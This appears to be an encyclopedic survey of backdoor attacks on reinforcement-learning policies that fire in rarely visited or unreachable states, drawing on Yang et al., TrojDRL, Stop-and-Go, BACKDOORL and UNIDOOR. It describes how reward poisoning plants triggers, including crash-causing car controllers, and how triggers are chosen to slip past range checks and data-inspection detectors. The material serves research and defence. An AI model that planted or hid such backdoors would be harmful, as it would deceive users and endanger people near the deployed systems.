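# Backdoors in reinforcement learning policies that are triggered by rarely visited states

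## What a backdoored policy is and what counts as a rare state

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward. Training produces a *policy*, which is a function (usually a neural network) that takes in what the program observes and outputs an action. A backdoor is a policy's hidden response to one particular situation, called the *trigger*. The policy does what its user wants in almost every situation, but the trigger makes it switch to a *target behaviour* that an attacker chose, such as a sharp turn in the middle of a junction.

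Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* that researchers have built backdoored policies since 2019, mostly in simulation. The choice of trigger matters because a user who tests a policy sees only the situations that the tests reach. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas and colleagues describe backdoor behaviour as confined to very specific conditions that typical evaluations do not cover. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to choose a trigger state that the policy seldom or never reaches in normal operation.

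### A small grid world

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a grid on which a program can move north, south, east or west. This section defines its terms with a slightly more complex version, in which a warehouse robot starts in the south-west corner of a five-by-five floor and has to reach a charging dock in the south-east corner.

The robot is the *agent*, and the floor with its rules is the *environment*. The *state* is the true condition of the environment, here the square on which the robot stands. The *observation* is what the policy receives, here the robot's column and row numbers. At each step the policy picks an *action*, one of the four moves. The floor is slippery, so the robot moves as intended nine times in ten and otherwise slides one square north, or stays put if a wall is in the way. Every move earns a *reward* of −1, and reaching the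 dock earns an additional +10.

An *episode* runs from the start until the robot docks or has made 100 moves. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and training searches for a policy with a high average return. In many tasks the sum is discounted, so a reward that arrives *t* steps into the episode is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is slightly less than 1.

Suppose training produces a policy that moves east on the bottom row and south everywhere else. An episode then takes five moves on average, including slides, and the average return is 5. This is the *clean policy*, trained without a backdoor.

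### How often a policy reaches each state

The clean policy spends most of its time on the bottom row. The robot reaches the north-west corner only if it slides all the way up the first column before it moves east, which happens in one episode out of 7,381. Each square in that column gets one ninth as many visits as the square south of it. The corner accounts for about 34 of every million steps.

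Shares of this kind make up the *visitation distribution*: how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) has the usual discounted formula:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \rho_0, \pi, p)$$

Here $\Pr(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state *s* at step *t*. The formula weights this probability by γ<sup>t</sup>, adds it up over all steps, and multiplies by 1 − γ so that the values for all states sum to 1. The result is close to a plain count of visits, except that later visits count for less, which *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a slight warping. Some authors call this quantity the "normalized occupancy measure".

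The three symbols after the bar are the starting distribution ρ₀, the policy π and the environment's rules of movement *p*, and a change in any of them can make a rare state common. If the floor becomes three times as slippery, the robot reaches the north-west corner about once in 51 episodes instead of once in 7,381. The clean policy never reaches the north-east corner, because it moves east only along the bottom row, but the robot visits that corner in every episode if a user starts it there. A claim that a state is rare is therefore incomplete unless it includes the policy, the environment and the starting distribution.

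### A policy with a switch

Let *T* be the set of states that count as the trigger. A backdoored policy is then a function in two pieces:

$$\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(s) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{clean}}(s) & \text{if } s \notin T\\ \pi_{\text{target}}(s) & \text{if } s \in T\end{cases}$$

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses this form, with a "winning" policy for ordinary states and a "failing" policy for triggered ones. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does the same after dividing the state space into normal and triggered states. On the warehouse floor, *T* could contain only the north-west corner, with "go north" as the target behaviour. A robot that ends up there pushes against the wall until its 100 moves run out, and its return is −100.

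The target behaviour can be something other than failing the task. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish policy-level backdoors, which replace the agent's long-term aim, from action-level backdoors, which force one chosen action for as long as the trigger is present. Their example of a policy-level backdoor is a car that drives to a hospital instead of a school, by whatever route. The trigger can also span several time steps, such as a series of moves by the opponent in a competitive game. In that case, Chen and colleagues treat whether the series has occurred as part of the state, so the two-piece function still depends only on the current state.

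A neural network only approximates this function, because one set of weights has to compute both pieces. Yu, Yin and colleagues therefore use "≈" in both halves of the definition in *BehaviorGuard* (2026). *BACKDOORL* (2021) clearly shows the gap between the ideal function and the network. For two-player games, Wang, Javed and colleagues first programmed a victim with two explicit branches and a flag showing whether the opponent was playing the trigger. They then trained a network to imitate recordings of the victim's games, leaving out the flag. The network had to infer the trigger from its visible effects and keep failing after the trigger ended.

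Such an approximation may ignore the trigger in some states, or show the target behaviour in states that only resemble the trigger. On the warehouse floor, this second error is most likely in the squares beside the corner. Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored policies assign slightly different probabilities to their actions even when no trigger is present, which would leave a detectable trace in states far from *T*.

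### Common, rare and unreachable triggers

A trigger in a commonly visited state is hard to hide. For example, if the attacker puts the trigger on the robot's starting square, every episode begins with the target behaviour and the first test exposes it.

The north-west corner is a *rare trigger*, a state that the robot can reach in the unmodified environment but seldom does in normal operation. An attacker can push the robot there or wait for it to slide there. The drawback is *accidental activation*, where the target behaviour appears without anyone presenting the trigger. Since 2021, researchers have studied how improbable a state must be to keep that risk low.

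Now suppose the trigger is "column 9, row 9". The floor has no such square, but the network accepts any two numbers and will still compute an action. This is an *unreachable trigger*, a valid input that never occurs in normal operation. To use it, the attacker must alter the robot's observation, and the access needed to do that can be hard to get on a physical machine. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can place a printed patch in front of a robot's camera but has no control over its laser scanner or its record of distance travelled.

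Researchers also distinguish *in-distribution* triggers, which consist only of observations that the unmodified environment can produce, however rarely, from *out-of-distribution* triggers, which someone has to add. The warehouse corner is an in-distribution trigger, and column 9 and the camera patch are out-of-distribution triggers.

An unreachable value can easily be mistaken for an ordinary one. In CartPole, a standard practice task, a cart slides along a track and has to keep a pole upright. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation lists cart positions from −4.8 to 4.8 as observations, but the episode ends as soon as the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4. Similarly, the listed pole angles extend 24 degrees to either side, but the episode ends at 12. A policy therefore never has to act in half of the listed range of positions. The last observation of an episode may fall just beyond 2.4,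 but the agent chooses no action in that terminal state.

Ma and colleagues placed one of their CartPole triggers in this gap. They overwrote the cart's position with −4.8 and linked that value to the action "push right". (A caption in the same paper gives −10 instead.) The value −4.8 is at the edge of the documented range, so a check that inputs stay within that range could let it through, even though the cart never reaches that position during play. When Ma and colleagues kept a CartPole backdoor triggered continuously, a policy that had balanced the pole for 495 steps on average dropped it after 10 or 11.

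Formal definitions can hide this difference. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) require triggered states to lie outside the task's state space, which they treat as part of a larger space, such as all possible laser scans of a given size. Ma and colleagues define triggered states as a subset of the state space. The value −4.8 can fit either definition, depending on whether "state space" means every input that the documentation allows or only the states that occur in play. Calling a trigger "a valid state" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which meaning is intended.

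### What the attacker controls and what the user can test

In the usual threat model, someone other than the user influences training. *PNAct* (2025) describes a user who hires a contractor to train a policy or downloads a finished one, then deploys it directly or after further training. Ma and colleagues also describe a manufacturer that ships a backdoor with a product update, an employee who plants one in the employer's product, and a stranger who takes a good policy from a sharing platform, tampers with it and reuploads it.

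Users who train a policy themselves can still end up with a backdoored one, because the simulator may come from someone else. Rathbun and colleagues study an attack in which the supplier's simulator alters some of the states it returns and the way it carries out some actions. The policy acquires the backdoor even though the user computes the rewards separately and the attacker can neither see nor change them. The attacker tries to keep the *poisoning rate*, the share of training steps altered, low enough to escape notice.

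The user can run the policy but does not know the trigger, and papers make different assumptions about the user's other resources. Guo and Huang assume the user has a clean environment for testing but cannot see the network's internal weights. Chen and colleagues assume the user has a simulator but accept that the environment under test may contain the attack. Yu and colleagues assume the user has only the final policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. A clean test environment is of limited help because it never produces an out-of-distribution trigger and produces a rare one only by chance.

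Two metrics measure how well an attack works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered cases in which the policy shows the target behaviour. The *clean-return gap* is the difference in average return between a clean and a backdoored policy when nobody presents a trigger. For the warehouse robot with its trigger in the north-west corner, the gap is about 0.01 on an average return of 5, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between test runs.

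Published attacks fall short of the ideal two-piece function by varying amounts. On CartPole, Ma and colleagues' method had a success rate of 98.1%, and without the trigger the policy scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is full performance. Over 13 combinations of task and training algorithm, with one backdoor in each policy, the success rate averaged 85.0% and the score without the trigger averaged 0.939.

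### Perturbations and ordinary failures

Some inputs make a policy misbehave without being backdoor triggers. An *adversarial perturbation* is a disturbance that an attacker adds to a policy's observations, and it can work on a policy that nobody tampered with during training. The attacker looks for an existing weakness, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and chooses its trigger in advance. Opponents can also exploit untampered policies. Ma and colleagues cite work in which specially trained opponents beat superhuman Go programs by steering them into bad decisions.

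A clean policy can also fail in an unfamiliar state. If the warehouse robot never visited the north-east corner during training, the network's choice there is a by-product of what it learned on other squares, and it may be a bad one. Someone who sees the robot push against a wall in that corner can't tell whether the cause is an accident of this kind or a rare trigger. It helps to compare the suspect policy with several others trained independently with trusted tools, though few users have the means to do so. If the others all cope with the corner and the suspect policy makes the same wrong move there every time, a backdoor becomes the more likely explanation.

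Some detection methods do not distinguish planted backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. Chen and colleagues count any sequence of an opponent's actions as a valid trigger if it leads the suspect policy to a low return, even if the cause is an ordinary weakness. This suits a user who only wants to know where the policy is unsafe, but finding such a sequence is not by itself evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

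## 2019: the first backdoored agents and the problem of accidental activation

The idea came from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks that stayed accurate on the user's test images but gave an answer the attacker had chosen when an image contained a small mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign. They added marked images with false labels to the training data, so ordinary training built the backdoor into the weights without any change to the network's architecture.

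### One network, two tasks

A policy learns from rewards and has no labels to falsify. An attacker who controls training can therefore plant a backdoor by changing what earns reward once the trigger has appeared. Normal episodes pay the user's reward, and triggered episodes pay the attacker's reward from the trigger onwards. A single network trains on both kinds of episode and has to learn both tasks. As one objective, this is:

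$$J(\pi) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{usr}}_t\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{adv}}_t\Big]$$

The left expectation is the average return over normal episodes, and the right one is the average return over triggered episodes. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case it is the share of training episodes that contain the trigger. Training produces a clean policy when *w* = 0, but when *w* = 1 it does not reward the policy for doing the user's task in the absence of the trigger.

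Between these extremes, the weight *w* matters mainly when the network cannot tell whether the trigger has appeared, because otherwise it could do the best thing in each case. Suppose that one observation looks the same to the network with and without the trigger, and that a wrong action loses one unit of reward in either case. The agent meets this observation in one of every 1,000 normal episodes and one of every ten triggered ones, and *w* is 0.2. The expected weighted loss from a wrong action is then 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for the user's objective and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the attacker's, so training favours the target behaviour. The attacker would have to lower *w* below about 0.01 to reverse this. Training therefore does least to prevent accidental activation in normal states that the policy rarely visits.

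In practice, attackers find a workable weight by trial and error. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) describe the procedure as multitask learning and report that it often worked when 10% to 20% of the data was triggered. To reach 20%, they ran two triggered environments alongside eight clean ones.

### A trigger that lasts one step

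In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a square grid from the bottom row to the top right corner. The grid contains holes in random positions, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in this block for one time step. Once the patch has appeared, the attacker wants the agent to go to the top left corner instead.

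In each episode, the agent receives a reward of +1 if it reaches the correct corner and −1 if it falls into a hole or behaves wrongly given the trigger. Before each episode, the training program chooses at random between a normal and a triggered environment. The probability of a triggered episode is 0.5 + *P*<sub>c</sub> − *P*<sub>t</sub>, where *P*<sub>c</sub> and *P*<sub>t</sub> are the agent's current performance in the normal and triggered environments. If the agent scores 0.9 without the trigger and 0.6 with it, the next episode has an 80% chance of containing the trigger. The weight *w* therefore shifts during training towards the task the agent performs worse on.

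Because the patch disappears after one step, the agent has to remember it. Yang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network that carries numbers forward from one time step to the next. Each unit stores a *cell state*, updated as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,u_t$$

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is new content computed from the current input and the network's previous output. The forget gate *f*<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the old value is kept, and the input gate *i*<sub>t</sub> sets how much new content is added. If *f*<sub>t</sub> stays near 1 and *i*<sub>t</sub> near 0, the stored value persists, so opening the input gate once can set a lasting flag. The unit passes a filtered version of its cell state, called the *hidden state*, to the rest of the network.

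Yang and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned such a flag by running a clean and a backdoored agent 350 times each, with and without the patch, on 27-by-27 grids. The patch appeared at step 12. In both agents, some units jumped briefly and recovered, while others did not respond. Only the backdoored agent had units that shifted at step 12 and stayed shifted for a long time.

Yang and colleagues then overwrote some of these values by hand while the agent was moving. The agent still avoided the holes but changed its destination, and the switch worked in both directions. This intervention is better evidence than the recordings because it shows that these units control where the agent goes. However, a lasting shift does not prove that an agent has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues expect that a clean agent would also need such a shift in some layouts, for example to complete a long U-turn.

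They also point out that an attacker could add a second trigger that returns the agent to normal, or delay the change in behaviour until a critical decision. Either would make it harder for a user to trace the misbehaviour to its cause.

### Switching without the trigger

Yang and colleagues trained both agents on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. On new grids like these, without the trigger, the agents reached the user's corner in 94.8% and 93.4% of 1,000 trials. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, evidently by mistake. A user who tested only on such grids would see a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the agents.

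Larger differences appeared on other grids. The table gives some of the success rates Yang and colleagues report. Success means reaching the user's corner when no trigger appears and the attacker's corner when one does.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
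| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On the empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner without being shown the patch. This was the first reported case of accidental activation in a backdoored agent. Yang and colleagues call it an "unintentional trigger". The 0% success rate overstates the problem, because a grid without holes is the same in every trial, so the 1,000 trials repeat a single failure.

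The 27-by-27 grids are more informative because the holes moved between trials. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent failed in about one in five trials on these grids. The holes are unlikely to be the main reason for these failures, since the same agent crossed such grids in 99.6% of triggered trials. Accidental activation is a more plausible explanation, though the success rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

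On the empty grid, Yang and colleagues traced the failure to a unit that stored the agent's destination. Its value jumped at around step 24, much as it would have if the patch had appeared, and the agent headed for the top left corner. They also found a triggered agent that lost its flag at about step 20 and went to the user's corner instead. They suspect that the input or forget gates malfunctioned, and note that most unintended triggers occurred in grids quite different from the training grids.

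For an agent with memory, a rare state can be a rare sequence of common observations. On the empty grid, the agent saw one empty block of squares after another. Each block was a common sight, but the long run of them was unusual. About one in ten squares in the training grids was a hole, so the agent had seldom gone far without seeing one. Yu and colleagues distinguish *instant* triggers, which take effect in a single step, from *sequential* triggers, which span several. In these terms, the attacker planted an instant trigger, and training accidentally produced a sequential one.

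Accidental activation lowers the agent's performance in normal use and may expose the backdoor. Yang and colleagues describe the attacker's problem in terms of *precision*, the share of activations caused by a real trigger, and *recall*, the share of real triggers that cause an activation. An attacker can add a large penalty for activating the hidden behaviour without the trigger. The agent then activates it less readily, which raises precision but lowers recall. More varied training grids might also reduce accidental activation.

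Yang and colleagues present this trade-off tentatively, based on their training runs. They expect a real attacker to prefer precision, which makes sense if the attacker can show the trigger again after a miss but cannot undo a failure the user has seen. From 2021, other researchers calculated how often accidental activation should occur and trained agents not to respond to near misses.

### A grey square in Atari games

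Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, used a more conspicuous trigger. They placed a three-by-three-pixel grey square in the top left corner of the screen in Atari video games, an area that supposedly plays no part in the game. In their published version of 2020, Kiourti and colleagues set three conditions for a successful backdoor. Let *J*(π, *E*) be the expected return of a policy π in the normal game *E*, let *Ẽ* be the game with the square on screen, and let π̃ be the backdoored policy:

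$$|J(\pi,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)|<\varepsilon_1, \qquad |J(\pi,E)-J(\pi,\tilde E)|<\varepsilon_2, \qquad \max\; J(\pi,\tilde E)-J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)$$

The condition with ε₁ keeps the clean-return gap small. The condition with ε₂ requires the square to have little effect on a clean policy, which rules out triggers that only exploit a weakness ordinary policies already have. Within these limits, the attacker makes the square as damaging as possible to the backdoored policy. This is the same trade-off as in the weighted sum, but the attacker sets the tolerable loss in normal play instead of the weight.

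Kiourti and colleagues altered only individual steps within a training episode. They considered a strong attacker, such as a training contractor, who can change the observation, action and reward, and a weak attacker, such as the supplier of a simulator, who can change only the observation and reward.

In the *targeted* version, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action whenever the square is visible. Rewarding that action is not enough, because the training algorithm makes an action more likely according to its *advantage*, the amount by which it beats the average result in that state. If every altered step earned +1, the network would learn to expect +1 whenever the square is visible, and the target action would have no advantage. The strong attacker therefore forces the target action in half of the altered steps and rewards it with +1, and forces other actions in the other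 half with a reward of −1. Ignoring later rewards, the average is then 0 and the target action has an advantage of 1. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 rewards in the game Breakout, the attack failed.

In the *untargeted* version, the attacker aims only to disrupt play. They substitute a random action whenever the square appears and always reward it with +1. The policy learns to act almost at random when it sees the square.

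Targeted attacks needed changes to 20,000 of 80 million training states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. Untargeted attacks needed between 80,000 and 320,000, or 0.1% to 0.4%. Spreading the 20,000 changes evenly over training on Breakout worked, but concentrating them at the beginning, middle or end did not. With a million altered states, the agent failed to learn the game at all, so an attacker can't make the backdoor reliable just by adding more poison. The 2019 version also reports that smaller patches needed more poisoning.

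The targeted policies chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was on screen. Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many consecutive states had to contain the square before the player lost a life. On Breakout, the average was 24 for the strong targeted attack and 32 for the untargeted one, compared with 822 for a clean policy shown the same square.

The effect on survival was weaker in other games. On Crazy Climber, the strong targeted policy lasted 423 states on average, compared with 664 for the clean policy, with standard deviations of almost 500. The damage was clearer in the scores, as the clean policy gained 13,870 points in that time and the backdoored one gained none.

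Kiourti and colleagues mention the accidental activations that Yang and colleagues had found, and report that their own attack does not reduce performance in a clean environment. In the 2019 version of their paper, the three kinds of backdoored Breakout policy survived for 621 to 741 states without the square, compared with 613 for the clean policy. Results varied between runs by far more than these differences.

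The choice of trigger may explain part of this, since a grey square in an unused corner is a clear signal that normal play is unlikely to reproduce. But Kiourti and colleagues tested each policy on the game it had trained on, whereas Yang and colleagues found most of their accidental activations in unfamiliar grids. The Atari results therefore don't show whether a policy with this trigger would also avoid accidental activation in unfamiliar conditions.

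Because the square is an out-of-distribution trigger, an attacker needs access to the policy's input to use it, and a defender can sometimes reconstruct it. Kiourti and colleagues tested their Breakout policies with Neural Cleanse, a program that tries to reconstruct the trigger of a backdoored image classifier. Neural Cleanse is designed for triggers that lead to a single output, so it recovered a patch close to the real one from the targeted policy but not from the untargeted one. Later poisoning methods, such as the one in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, account for users who enforce limits on the rewards.

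### Trigger states as proof of ownership

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed using the same two-task structure to identify stolen policies. The owner trains one network on both the main task and a small secret environment, where only one sequence of actions earns reward. If a suspect policy follows that sequence, it is probably a copy.

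Behzadan and Hsu's definition requires that the two sets of states share no members, $\mathbb{S}' \cap \mathbb{S} = \emptyset$, but have the same number of dimensions so that one network can process both. For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, they chose four identifying states with the cart at −5 or 5 and the pole at −25 or 25 degrees. These unreachable values lie just outside the documented ranges, so a simple range check would catch them, unlike the −4.8 in *UNIDOOR*.

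The correct actions alternate between right and left and lead around the four states in a loop. Each correct action earns +1, and any mistake earns -1 and ends the episode. Training included one loop episode after every ten CartPole episodes. Since the two tasks share no states, the network could learn one without getting worse at the other. The marked policy reached the maximum of 500 in both. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 on CartPole but averaged only 1.4, 2.43 and 2.81 in the loop.

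Ownership marks can also be activated by accident, when an unmarked policy happens to follow the secret sequence. Behzadan and Hsu advise designers to make this unlikely, but add that more complex sequences take longer to train. Their own loop has only four states with two possible actions in each, so a policy that always acts the same way in the same state can respond in only 16 ways, one of which follows the loop indefinitely. Three failures by unmarked policies to follow the loop are therefore weak evidence that the mark is unique.

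Behzadan and Hsu recognised that an attacker could use their scheme to plant a backdoor, for example in a self-driving policy, and that tests with random inputs might not find it. They also suggested a benign use, in which a secret sequence of observations puts an agent into a safe halting mode.

Later work on ownership marks moved away from unreachable states. In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) objected that a thief could easily recognise the strange environment and falsify the policy's outputs during the check. They also noted that nobody had tested whether the mark survives further training. They instead used sequences of ordinary states in which the policy does not strongly favour any action and can still complete the task after taking a different one. The owner changes the action probabilities in those states and later uses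 a statistical test to check for the change.

Some recent watermarks use no trigger states. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) hides a signal in the small random variations that many robot policies add to their movements. The probability of each action stays the same at any single step, but successive variations follow a secret pattern that an auditor can detect in video footage. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) gives a practical reason for avoiding triggers in commercial robots: the provider has to edit the policy's weights, calibrate the trigger and have a separate trigger behaviour for each customer.

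## 2020 to 2022: triggers made from situations that can arise in the environment

An attacker needs access to an Atari agent's input to show it a grey square. From 2020, researchers replaced such marks with situations that an attacker can bring about in the world, such as a car in front that slows down or an opponent that stands still. The agent's sensors pick up the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the observation. The drawback is that other people can bring about the same situation by chance. Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 grid-world experiments build on the same idea, as do later attacks triggered by a robot's own physical state.

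### A trigger made of speeds and distances

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in the controller of a self-driving car that clears traffic jams. When people try to drive round a circular track at a constant speed, small differences in their driving grow into waves in which cars repeatedly stop and start. A single self-driving car can remove these waves by controlling its own speed. Wang and colleagues simulated 21 vehicles, one of them self-driving, on a 230-metre single-lane track. The self-driving car's policy earned more reward when all vehicles drove close to the speed limit and changed speed little. A controller without the backdoor needed about 50 seconds to even out the traffic, which then moved at about 3.8 metres per second (m/s) with gaps of about 5 metres.

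The trigger is a region of traffic conditions, defined by the speed of the self-driving car, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. In the *insurance attack*, the region is centred on 4.02 m/s for the self-driving car, 1.99 m/s for the car in front and a gap of 2.36 m. A clean controller brakes here, but the backdoored one accelerates and hits the car in front. The attacker drives the front car and can claim on insurance, because many countries hold the driver behind responsible.

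The *congestion attack* is designed to bring the waves back. In its main trigger region, centred on 3.94 m/s, 3.35 m/s and 12.31 metres, the backdoor makes the self-driving car brake sharply. In a second region, where the car is moving slowly, the backdoor makes it accelerate again.

Wang and colleagues had to choose trigger conditions that traffic can produce, whereas an attacker who draws on an image can choose almost any pattern. Speeds had to lie between zero and the highest speed a vehicle reaches on a free road, and vehicles could not overlap. For the insurance attack, the self-driving car also had to be within a *critical distance* of the car in front, close enough that a human driver would have to brake hard if that car suddenly slowed down. The car in front had to be going faster than its distance from the car ahead of it would normally allow, so that slowing down would be natural.

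These limits vary from driver to driver, so Wang and colleagues used 800 samples from the simulation to estimate the distributions of quantities such as the critical distance, drivers' reaction times and normal braking rates. They placed a narrow bell curve over each sampled value and averaged the curves. They then looked for conditions that satisfied the limits with a probability of about 95%. This method measures plausibility only in the simulator, where all the human drivers follow one mathematical model.

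### Two conditions for a successful backdoor

Let π be the clean controller, π̃ the backdoored one, *D* the set of plausible observations and *T* the trigger region within it. For each observation *x* in *T*, the attacker chooses an action *y*(*x*). Wang and colleagues require:

$$\Pr_{x\sim T}\big(\|\tilde\pi(x)-y(x)\|>\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}\big)<\delta_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D\setminus T}\big(\|\tilde\pi(x)-\pi(x)\|>\varepsilon_{\text{ben}}\big)<\delta_{\text{ben}}$$

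These conditions relax the two-piece function. In all but rare cases, the controller's action must be close to the attacker's action inside *T* and to the clean controller's action outside it. The conditions compare individual actions, whereas Kiourti and colleagues had compared returns.

Neither condition limits how often ordinary traffic enters *T*. If traffic entered *T* every few minutes, the car would keep crashing, but the controller would still satisfy both conditions. A low rate of accidental activation is therefore a separate requirement.

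To meet the two conditions, Wang and colleagues returned to the method used for image classifiers. They recorded the clean controller's actions on genuine observations, added triggered observations with malicious actions, and retrained the network on the mixture. The mixture contained 80,000 genuine samples and 800 triggered ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%.

### Crashes and jams on the test circuits

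In the congestion attack, the car in front slowed to 3.64 m/s. The backdoored car braked at 2.1 m/s² and sped up again five seconds later. The clean controller would have accelerated gently instead of braking. Stop-and-go waves reappeared about 25 seconds after the first braking, and some cars came to a standstill.

In the insurance attack, the car in front drove at about 2.2 m/s for one second. The backdoored car accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed, while the clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² in the same situation and avoided a collision. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack from 20 starting conditions, and it succeeded every time. It also worked when they trained the controller with a penalty on large weights to check whether overfitting was the cause.

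They then tried the insurance attack on a two-lane circuit with 21 vehicles in each lane. The backdoored car crashed again, although it accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² instead of the intended 0.69 m/s². It was about two metres from the car in front and closing at two metres per second, so failing to brake was enough to cause the collision.

Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor reduced normal reward by at most 1%. On the single-lane circuit, the backdoored controller averaged a reward of 468.198 and the clean one 469.210, a difference of 0.2%. In these runs the attacker's car never slowed down to trigger the backdoor. The paper does not report how often ordinary traffic enters the trigger region, or what happens when an innocent driver brakes hard, which could produce the same speeds and distances as the attack.

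### Hiding from inspection is different from being rare

Wang and colleagues had another kind of stealth in mind. They chose trigger values close to genuine data so that someone inspecting the training set would not notice them. They measured closeness with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar x)}$$

Here x̄ is the mean of the genuine samples, and the matrix Σ describes how much speeds and gaps vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for less in directions where genuine samples vary widely. Triggers had to lie within the distance that encloses 99% of genuine samples.

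For the congestion attack, this limit was 26.98 and the trigger region was centred at 15.48. For the insurance attack, the region was centred at 8.8. These are probably squared distances, because at most 1% of samples with four variables can be 20 or more units from their mean. Squaring does not affect the comparison.

Wang and colleagues then tested two methods for finding poisoned samples:

- *Spectral signatures* looks at the network's internal representation of each sample and flags samples that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation. The triggered samples fell within the range of the genuine ones.
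- *Activation clustering* sorts the network's internal activations into two groups, which should separate clearly if one group is poisoned. A standard measure of separation was 0.74 for the genuine data and 0.75 for the poisoned data, so this test also found nothing.

Making a trigger blend in with the training data can conflict with keeping it rare. Suppose an attacker needs the trigger to appear in 1% of the warehouse robot's training steps. If the trigger is in the north-west corner, the training log will contain 10,000 visits to the corner per million steps, compared with about 34 in a clean log, so counting the visits exposes the poisoning. A trigger on the bottom row would blend in, but the robot would show the target behaviour in almost every episode.

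Whether an attacker should choose a trigger that blends in or one that is rare depends on what the user can check. Blending in helps when the attacker supplies training data and someone else trains the policy, while rarity helps when the user runs the finished policy for a long time. In the threat model that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker hands over a finished controller. A user who never receives the training data cannot run either of the two tests, but can still discover the backdoor if the trigger occurs by accident and causes a crash.

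### An opponent that stands still

In a two-player game, each player's observations depend on the actions of both. *PolicyCleanse* (2023) points out that one player can manipulate what the other observes through its moves. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues used such moves as triggers in four contests between simulated robots. In two versions of *Run to Goal*, one with four-legged robots and one with two-legged robots, each robot races to its own finish line. In *You Shall Not Pass*, one robot tries to block the other, and in *Sumo*, each tries to make the other fall.

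Wang, Javed and colleagues used an opponent standing still, usually at the start of the game, as the trigger. They wanted a trigger that was less conspicuous than a strange movement but not too similar to normal play. They relied on judgement for this and do not report how often normal opponents stand still.

Because an LSTM's memory of the trigger fades once the opponent starts moving again, they wanted the victim to lose quickly. They trained a policy for this purpose by maximising:

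$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(c-r_t)$$

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the normal reward and *c* is a negative constant that penalises every additional step. The resulting policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a policy that did nothing. The victim learned its losing behaviour from this policy.

The table shows how often the victim won. The last column gives the results after Wang, Javed and colleagues trained the victim further on 1,000 normal games, a common defence known as *fine-tuning*.

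| Game | Clean policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | With trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four legs | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal, two legs | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the victim did not always lose. In the two-legged version of Run to Goal, the backdoor mostly caused ties, which rose from 0.7% to 69.3% of games, while losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%.

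Without the trigger, the backdoored policy performed about as well as the clean one in three of the four contests. In Sumo, its win rate was 7.4 percentage points lower and it tied more often. Accidental activation of the trigger could explain this, since the trigger also leads to more ties in Sumo, but so could imperfect imitation.

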